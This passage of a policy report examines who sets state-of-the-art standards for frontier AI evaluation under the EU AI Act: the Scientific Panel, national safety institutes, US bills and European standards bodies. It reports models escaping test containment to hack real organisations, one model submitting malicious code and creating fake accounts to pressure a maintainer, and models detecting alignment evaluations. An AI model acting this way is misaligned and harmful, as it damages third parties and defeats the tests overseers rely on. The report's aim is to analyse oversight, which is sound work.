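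Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung have a different sort of stake, because they led the drafting of the Code that they would now help to interpret. They know better than almost anyone what problem a phrase such as "at least state-of-the-art" was meant to solve. But the signatories agreed to the published text, and a drafter may remember an intention that didn't survive the negotiations. If the panel advised that Appendix 3 requires ten attempts, a provider could object that the drafters were adding a number they had failed to put in the Code. Having drafted the Code, they would also find it awkward to advise that part of it is out of date.

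### Can a field this small do without such ties?

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that conflicts of interest have to be eliminated because they cannot be managed. ICCL says AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, partly to influence regulators indirectly. It expected the Commission to find enough experts without conflicts, since the EU and its member states fund leading academics themselves. ICCL suggested that conflicted experts could join the Advisory Forum instead if the Commission couldn't find enough.

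Zenner takes the opposite view. He argues that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work, and that this is acceptable if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

Zenner's argument about expertise is stronger than ICCL's for evaluations of frontier models. Providers control access to unreleased models, so a rule against all past contact with them would exclude many of the people who have tested one. The field is also small. According to the University of Cambridge, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at the same Cambridge research centre, and two more used to work there. ICCL's position is more practical for questions that researchers can study on openly available models, such as how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

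A panel that is impartial as a group may still not satisfy a court. ICCL pointed to a case about Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence whose maker had applied to the European Medicines Agency for approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains that the agency must ensure that its experts have no conflict of interest, and cannot require the applicant to prove that one of them was biased. The Court annulled the refusal because of one expert's conflict, according to Global Compliance News (2024). It held that overlapping roles can compromise impartiality regardless of how the expert behaved.

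A provider fined after an unfavourable panel opinion could make a similar argument, since the experts in the medicines case also only advised. But the Commission can fine a provider without asking the panel, so it could defend a decision more easily if its own staff had checked the evidence independently. Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi’s EU Approval* reports that the medicines ruling also delayed the EU's approval of Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug.

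Recusal, where a member with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, works well when the conflict is narrow. If Mazeika sat out an opinion on WMDP, the Commission could still choose a rapporteur and two contributors from 59 other people. Recusal works badly for a broad question, such as whether providers should use more outside testing, because everyone who works for an evaluation organisation has an interest in the answer, and the panel would lose much of its practical knowledge if they all withdrew. Similarly, keeping the Code's drafters away from every question about the Code would exclude them from much of the panel's work. As a compromise, the panel could hear such members as witnesses and let others write the opinion.

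Recusal also makes an alert harder to adopt. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, and on a literal reading those who abstain still count toward the total. If ten of the 60 members withdrew, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50, or 62% of them.

Disclosure lets outsiders look for members' ties and discount their advice accordingly, but it does not remove those ties or reveal a shared outlook, such as a belief among professional evaluators that more evaluation is usually the answer. The Commission publishes the declarations on its website but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results, so readers have to know where to look. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish which interests it considers conflicts or which members abstained. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the Commission acted on a declared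 interest.

### The first six months

The panel's first prominent task arose from tests that had gone wrong. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. These cases matter for the state of the art because a test that draws out a model's full hacking ability must also keep the model away from real targets.

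On 9 October, three weeks after Google's disclosure, the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen. It discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The report also raised a legal question that scientists cannot settle, which is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

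After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject in October, but the public accounts do not distinguish its questions from the Office's, so the panel's influence is hard to measure.

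The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, nearly a quarter of the way through its members' two-year term. In the morning, the AI Office presented its enforcement work and the priorities on which it wanted scientific input, and invited members to suggest their own topics for discussion. In the afternoon, the members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no opinion on methods and no qualified alert.

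### Strong on knowledge, short of time

The panel's expertise is its main advantage over the AI Office. Its members include people who have designed evaluations, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Most members work at universities and keep their jobs while they serve. The rules call for "the necessary effort" on their tasks but set no number of hours. A rapporteur and two contributors working part-time could review studies of repeated attempts and judge which are convincing. They would struggle to run such a study, because membership gives them neither a laboratory nor access to unreleased models. The Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but then they work for the Commission, which may have to take them off a panel task to avoid a conflict of interest.

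The panel is more independent of providers than most bodies with comparable knowledge, but it depends heavily on the institution it advises. The Commission selects its members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, assigns and pays for their work, and can dismiss members who break the independence or confidentiality rules. The secretariat must also agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and their right to start their own inquiries gives that rule some practical effect. Even so, the AI Office's choice of questions can matter more than any control over the answers. If the Office never asks whether one attempt is enough, the panel's busy academics may never examine it. An opinion on a topic the Office had not chosen would be the best early evidence of independence.

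The panel can react quickly when something goes wrong, as the October meeting showed, and the AI Office has short deadlines for answering it. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for an opinion, but the panel's rules of procedure can. To keep up with the Code's six-month cycle for model reports, the panel would need to finish a narrow opinion, such as one on the number of attempts, within a few months. A small drafting team could realistically do that for a short question, but a general survey of evaluation methods could easily take longer than the members' first term.

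The panel's mandate comes directly from the Act, and it must publish its opinions, so others can examine its reasoning. Its advice needs no separate appeal procedure because a provider can challenge any binding decision that relies on it. Nationality quotas spread the seats across Europe, but they do not give a voice to the people who would bear the risks, and how much risk those people should bear is not a scientific question. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that in November the panel's chair discussed cooperation with the member states and the Advisory Forum. Consulting them on how much risk people should bear would help.

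Confidentiality is the greater obstacle to public trust. If an opinion rests on a provider's records, the secretariat may have to withhold the passages that explain it, and the exception for the Union's strategic interests is broad enough to cover politically awkward findings. The panel could avoid much of this by assessing evaluation methods separately from individual cases. For example, it can use published experiments to judge whether one attempt is enough for a certain type of hacking task, without naming a company or using its confidential records. But the panel cannot run those experiments itself, so someone else has to run them on models as capable as the ones in dispute.

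## National AI safety institutes and their international network

Government safety institutes are the public bodies best placed to run those experiments. They test advanced AI models and study testing methods, and the two most active, in the United Kingdom and the United States, have examined frontier models before release. They have more hands-on experience than the AI Office and more time for testing than the Scientific Panel's part-time academics. But they depend on providers for access to unreleased models, and their governments fund and direct them.

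### A large institute and a small one

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). No statute defines its task, so ministers could change that task without asking Parliament. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security, and says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, which know more about real attacks than most AI researchers.

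Its American counterpart belongs to NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still call it CAISI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes an executive order that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which the center's new name fits.

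According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts about five frontier developers. Split evenly, CAISI's budget would provide $2 million a year to evaluate each developer, and that would have to pay for computing and specialists in every kind of risk.

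The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would fill in. No statute establishes CAISI, but a House committee advanced a bill in June that would do so and authorise its funding, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026).

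### Access on other people's terms

Providers show both institutes unreleased models voluntarily, and no law in either country requires them to. In August 2024, for example, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar arrangements.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. Jones reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Only American organisations received the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access. The Commerce Department had banned exports of the previous generation over the summer, so the US government may have been as responsible for the omission as Anthropic. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week, and it later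 tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, a decision in another country can leave a British authority on evaluation without access to an important model.

American providers have stronger reasons to cooperate with CAISI, whose parent department can block their exports. CAISI also plays a part in the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that government approval before release is already the administration's approach in practice. But *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the process were confidential. The framework's methods may be excellent, but other evaluators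 cannot copy or criticise them, so they do little to establish the state of the art.

### What early access reveals

AISI used its access to Mythos 5.2 before release to measure how often the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model did so in 96% of cases. This affects the value of many other tests, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and a good result is then a poor guide to ordinary use. Outsiders could run a similar test after the release, but by then the provider has already decided that the model is safe enough.

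*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own measurement of the same tendency, which used a different method. The company used tools that read the model's internal states and scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. These results and the British figure can both be right, because the British figure covers suspicion whether or not it influenced a decision. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to know how far to discount a reassuring result.

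AISI had a serious accident in July 2026 despite its technical skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, which closely resembled the invented hacking task. Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

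The accident complicates the argument for more attempts. Such actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If runs are independent, an evaluator who allowed ten attempts in that set-up would have had about a 90% chance of at least one such action (1 − 0.79^10). A rule that requires ten attempts must therefore also require better containment. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and on 4 August it published an incident report that other testers can learn from. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have had comparable accidents. I think the episode reflects worse on the institute's precautions than on its knowledge.

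### Ten members look for common methods

The two institutes belong to a network that governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates the network in 2026.

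The network started with joint tests. In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Singapore then led an exercise in which members tested two downloadable models on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The categories of harm were the same in every language, but the translators and human reviewers differed. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI judge that scored the same answers. The teams concluded that reviewers needed clearer instructions and that translations needed to suit the local culture.

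A third exercise tested AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. Because agent testing was still new, members focused on problems with the tests rather than the models' scores.

In February 2026, the network listed what its members did and did not agree on in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The eight points of agreement are broad, and few competent evaluators would object to them. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty and consider different languages. A provider could satisfy all eight points whether it gave a model one attempt at each task or a hundred.

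The five open questions are more informative:

- whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm;
- what to prioritise when money and time are short;
- how much information to share;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

The provider and its critic disagree about the hacking test because they have different attackers in mind. The EU's Code already ties elicitation to a risk scenario, but the network had not agreed that every evaluation needs such a scenario.

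By July, individual members had published their own answers to three of the questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as weapons-related test data or ways around safeguards. France's advised evaluators with few resources to work out first which results would change a decision, then begin with light tests. No member had published an answer on risk models or report templates.

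### Advice for people who run tests

The network completed its first guidance around a meeting in Seoul that same month. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI opened for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step towards voluntary practices. The network's document still cited that first draft in July. The two documents take the same basic approach, but AI 800-2 gives more detail on objectives and on which tests suit which tasks, while the network's document adds practical advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation.

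Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then have to show that the chosen test measures it. For example, a quiz about hacking techniques may be a good test of knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that a model can break into a server. Evaluators should also check whether the models have seen the questions in training and whether the test is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them.

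To compare models, the network distinguishes how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. The number of attempts is part of both, because it determines how long the model may keep trying and what counts as a success.

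The network's advice on elicitation is the most specific. Evaluators improve prompts and settings by trial and error, and if they do this on the same tasks that produce the final score, the resulting set-up can work poorly on most other tasks. The network calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

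This protection makes the results less precise. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and an evaluator explores with 4, tunes on 150 and keeps 46 for the final measurement. If the model solves 9 of the 46, it scores about 20%, with a usual 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 31%. With the same success rate on all 200 tasks, the interval would be about 14% to 25%. The network treats its percentages for dividing the tasks as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with many tasks can tune on a smaller share.

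Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, hosting company, exact version of the test code and all settings. Reviewers can use the logs to spot a model that found the answers online or deleted a failing check instead of solving the task. Logs also matter in a dispute. If the provider in the hacking example had logged a thousand separate runs, an outsider could group them in tens and estimate the ten-attempt score without access to the model, as long as the runs were independent.

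### Agents and other gaps

The network's guidance does not cover the hacking test. A model that breaks into a server is acting as an agent, and the guidance excludes agent evaluations, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to them. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of what models tend to do, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The EU Code requires providers to assess several of these.

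Agents are harder to test because small differences accumulate. If a break-in takes 20 steps and one mistake ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts (0.95^20). Better tools that raise the success rate per step to 99% would lift this to 82%. The evaluator chooses the tools, the software that connects them to the model, and the test environment, so two careful teams can get very different results from the same model.

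For these problems, the network refers readers to AI 800-2 and to work by others, including the evaluation organisation METR. AI 800-2 was itself open to improvement on this point, and Princeton researchers sent NIST their findings on agent reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability matters more to a company that wants an agent to do its accounts than to an attacker, who may need only one success. A test that rewards consistency could therefore understate the danger.

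The network advises evaluators to run each task several times to reduce uncertainty, to balance the number of runs against the budget, and to document that choice and how they count successes. It warns that the number of attempts affects the result when a single success is enough to solve a task, and cites AISI research in which larger evaluation budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks. Such evidence would help settle the dispute, but the network has not used it to set a minimum. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and how to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested when it does not say so.

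Work has begun on some of the gaps. Members plan to concentrate on agents next. CAISI has drafted guidance on human uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). NIST also runs a voluntary programme that gives models unseen test data, initially for image analysis. According to Defense One (2026), one goal is to determine the state of the art in model performance, which is a separate question from the state of the art in evaluation.

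### Exposed to politics

The institutes take no payment from the companies they test, and AISI's report on Mythos 5.2 suggests that it is willing to publish findings a provider may dislike. They are less independent of governments. A new administration can change an institute's name, priorities and leaders within months. The US and the UK both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, signalling a shift towards national security and, in the American case, innovation.

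ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and that Congress started asking why in August. Two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official justified the plan by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect CAISI to gain influence and perhaps money.

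Both effects are possible, but influence inside the White House would not make CAISI an authority for anyone outside it. European regulators, researchers and rival providers can use only what it publishes. For now, that is mainly guidance on methods and some work with partners, such as a chemistry test with Scale AI, reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI supplies data to model developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. The test may still be sound, but these ties give outsiders good reason to inspect it.

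### Guidance that binds nobody

A single institute can work faster than the network. AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, while the network took 20 months after its launch to issue its first guidance, which covers the simplest kind of evaluation. Its ten members could easily take another year to agree on agent testing, during which providers will release several more generations of models.

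The network's guidance is not binding. The network has no power over its members, and its members mostly have no power over providers. The exception is the EU, a member that can fine companies. Its AI Office could cite the guidance when it asks a provider to justify a test, and a provider that had tuned its prompts on the final test questions would have trouble defending itself. But the guidance is better suited to showing that a test was careless than that it was state of the art, because it describes sound common practice for evaluators who may be new to the work, while the Code's standard is the forefront of the field.

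The network's membership also limits its legitimacy. It includes no Latin American government, and China is not a member, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest models. Members can test many of those models without permission because the weights are downloadable, so China's absence limits the network's knowledge less than its representativeness. A Chinese provider that sells in Europe could reasonably object to a standard that the American and British governments helped write without China's involvement.

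### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals in the US Congress would give AI evaluation legal force, which it lacks in the United States. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government would decide |
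|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether each advanced model may be released |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, whether to block a release, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

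The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and the only one with support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer.

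Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would no longer need an invitation to run the hacking task themselves, and could do so before a company used the model even internally. One department would measure the model's performance, set the standard it had to meet and enforce that standard. The other two bills leave the testing to private organisations, so someone would still have to decide whether an organisation that allows a model one attempt is testing properly. Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act would give that person little basis for deciding.

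The quality of any of these regimes would depend on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a similar proposal, which would require testing before release, would work only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are so few frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Government testing could plausibly be more independent of companies, but political independence would remain a problem because the Commerce Secretary serves the president and also has to promote American industry.

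The SAFE AI Act's main practical weakness is delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would apply from December 2028.

An American standard would have no legal force in Europe, but it would affect disputes there because largely the same companies sell in both markets. A provider that had to allow ten attempts under the American standard could hardly argue to the AI Office that ten was unreasonable. If the American regulator accepted one attempt, the provider would cite that, and the AI Office would need published evidence to explain why Europe expects more.

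## Standards bodies

For toys, lifts and machinery, EU legislators set the aim of a rule and standards organisations work out the technical detail. For AI, that job belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. In June 2021, three years before the AI Act became law, they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The committee has no power over any company, but its standards can gain more legal force than anything the Scientific Panel or the safety institutes publish.

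### From request to legal effect

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that names the parts of the law to cover and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC may refuse, but they usually accept.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft. National standards bodies appoint these experts, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The draft moves on when the experts reach consensus.
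3. In the enquiry, national bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. The experts then revise it.
4. National bodies hold a formal vote. A rejection can send the draft back for another round.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and usually sell it.
6. The Commission checks the text against its request and the Act. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

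In the third step, experts can deal with a bitter dispute by deleting the passage that caused it. For example, if countries could not agree on a minimum number of attempts for hacking tests, the committee could drop the number. The standard would then pass more easily, but the dispute would remain unresolved.

The sixth step creates the presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a harmonised standard required ten attempts, a provider that ran ten could rely on it, and the AI Office would have to show that the test still broke the law. Standards are voluntary, so another provider could run one attempt and justify that choice itself. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. Article 55 of the Act treats codes as a stopgap, letting providers rely on them until a harmonised standard is published.

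The presumption would also protect a provider that followed an outdated standard. If a standard allowed one attempt and researchers later found that far more were needed, the AI Office would have to rebut the presumption in each case. Alternatively, a member state or the European Parliament could object to the standard, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference.

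### No harmonised standard for frontier models

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request known as M/593 in 2023, then replaced it with M/613 in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and none covers the duty to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 55.

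The Commission could ask for such a standard under Article 40, which provides for requests that cover the duties of model providers "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to see how the Code worked first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The regulation that amended the Act in July 2026 calls for more standards, but according to the European Union, these should help companies whose products fall under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and other product safety laws.

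CEN and CENELEC can also start work without a request, but the resulting standard would carry no presumption of conformity. International standards carry none either. Two worldwide organisations, ISO and IEC, have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, and has a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. European committees prefer to build on such texts, but the European Commission does not always let them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management because the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and had a different overall aim. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard. An SC 42 method for testing frontier models could serve as evidence of good practice in Europe, but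 a provider that followed it would still have to show that it complied with the Act.

Under Article 41, if the standards organisations fail to produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, with the same presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. That would suit the hacking dispute well, because the provider could keep its one-attempt test only if it proved the test as good as ten attempts. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must first have requested a standard and then met with a refusal, a missed deadline or an inadequate text. It has requested nothing on model evaluation, so it cannot use Article 41 there for now. Even for high-risk systems, where the deadline had passed, the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications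 and might issue guidance instead.

### Forty-one months to the first standard

JTC 21 missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 set in the original request of May 2023. The new request, adopted on 23 June 2025, gave the committee ten weeks, until 31 August, although press reports in May had described an internal timetable that ran past August 2026.

The committee's secretariat told member states that the work was delayed because the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard (slides reproduced in Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). A committee on frontier model testing would face the same problems, and they would probably be worse because fewer people know the subject and the methods change faster.

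CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' governing boards took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

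Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is true, but an enquiry is less useful if the drafters can postpone responding to comments. Under these rules, a critic could point out during the enquiry that one attempt is too few, and the standard could still be published unchanged. The Commission's review would then be the only remaining chance to catch the mistake before the standard gave a presumption of conformity.

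EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took effect almost 41 months after the original request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how providers of high-risk systems organise, control and document their work. The target date for the six delayed drafts is the end of December, and the request expires on 28 February 2027.

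Legislators changed the law to accommodate the committee's delays. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The July 2026 regulation postponed those rules, citing the late standards as one reason. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will now take full effect in 2028.

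Legislators can't easily do the same for frontier models, because the duty to evaluate them already applies. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and JTC 21 worked at the same speed, the first harmonised standard on model evaluation would arrive around June 2030. By then, providers would have been through about seven of the Code's six-month cycles for updating model reports. The committee might be quicker the second time, since it has learned how to draft for the AI Act. But companies had been running quality management systems for decades before JTC 21 wrote a standard for them, and nobody has comparable experience with testing AI agents.

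### Consolidated findings or the forefront

Even a fast committee would work to a different definition of the state of the art from the Code's, which refers to the forefront of research. The Commission's request defines it as a developed stage of technical capability, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. The request adds that this does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental. The core of the request's definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international vocabulary of standardisation.

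It is a consolidated finding that repeated attempts raise a model's score on hacking tasks. But if one laboratory published a new set of tools last month that doubles the success rate of each attempt, a provider might have to use something as good under the Code. A standards committee would wait until others had tried the tools, found their faults and adopted them widely. Waiting is sensible for a lift cable, because the old cable is still safe, but with a frontier model an attacker may already be using the new tools.

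For high-risk systems, the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 55 leaves out the words "generally acknowledged", which supports the view that frontier models have to meet a more demanding test. But Article 55 also uses the word "standardised", which counts against that view.

A harmonised standard for models could therefore make the Act easier to satisfy. If JTC 21 used its usual definition of the state of the art, a provider could comply using methods that were good practice two years earlier, and the AI Office would have to prove that they were inadequate. The Commission could write a stricter definition into a new request, but the experts would then have to agree on the most advanced methods, on which they are least likely to agree.

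### Who takes part

JTC 21 draws participants from organisations in more than 20 countries, and national bodies vote on its drafts, so no single company can push a text through. Groups representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment also have a right to take part, with EU funding. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000. These groups have some influence: Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the beginning. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the network of safety institutes gives the public this kind of representation.

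Critics doubt that these groups can match the companies. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire whose results are on a platform with restricted access. It is also a headcount, so it doesn't reflect that a full-time standards specialist at a large company can attend more meetings than an academic who volunteers. The "independents" could include consultants who have AI companies as clients.

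These doubts are hard to resolve because the experts' employers are not public. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. Members of the Scientific Panel must publish their interests, but the Commission opposes similar rules for standards committees because such rules would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. This argument is reasonable for high-risk systems, which have many providers of different sizes, but weaker for frontier models, where the few companies that know most about a test would also have to pass it.

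### What the courts have opened up

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union limit the secrecy. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although a private organisation writes it, and that the Commission must closely monitor how it is drafted. If a harmonised standard called for "realistic" elicitation, the Court could therefore rule on what "realistic" meant.

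*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024) followed from the same idea. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toy safety, which were on sale but not free. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people need to be able to read the law. Shops still charge for such texts. For example, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a paid download. But anyone can now ask the Commission for a copy of a standard once its reference is in the Official Journal.

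The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, notes that the Court took no position on drafts, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission holds that these documents are not law and that it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

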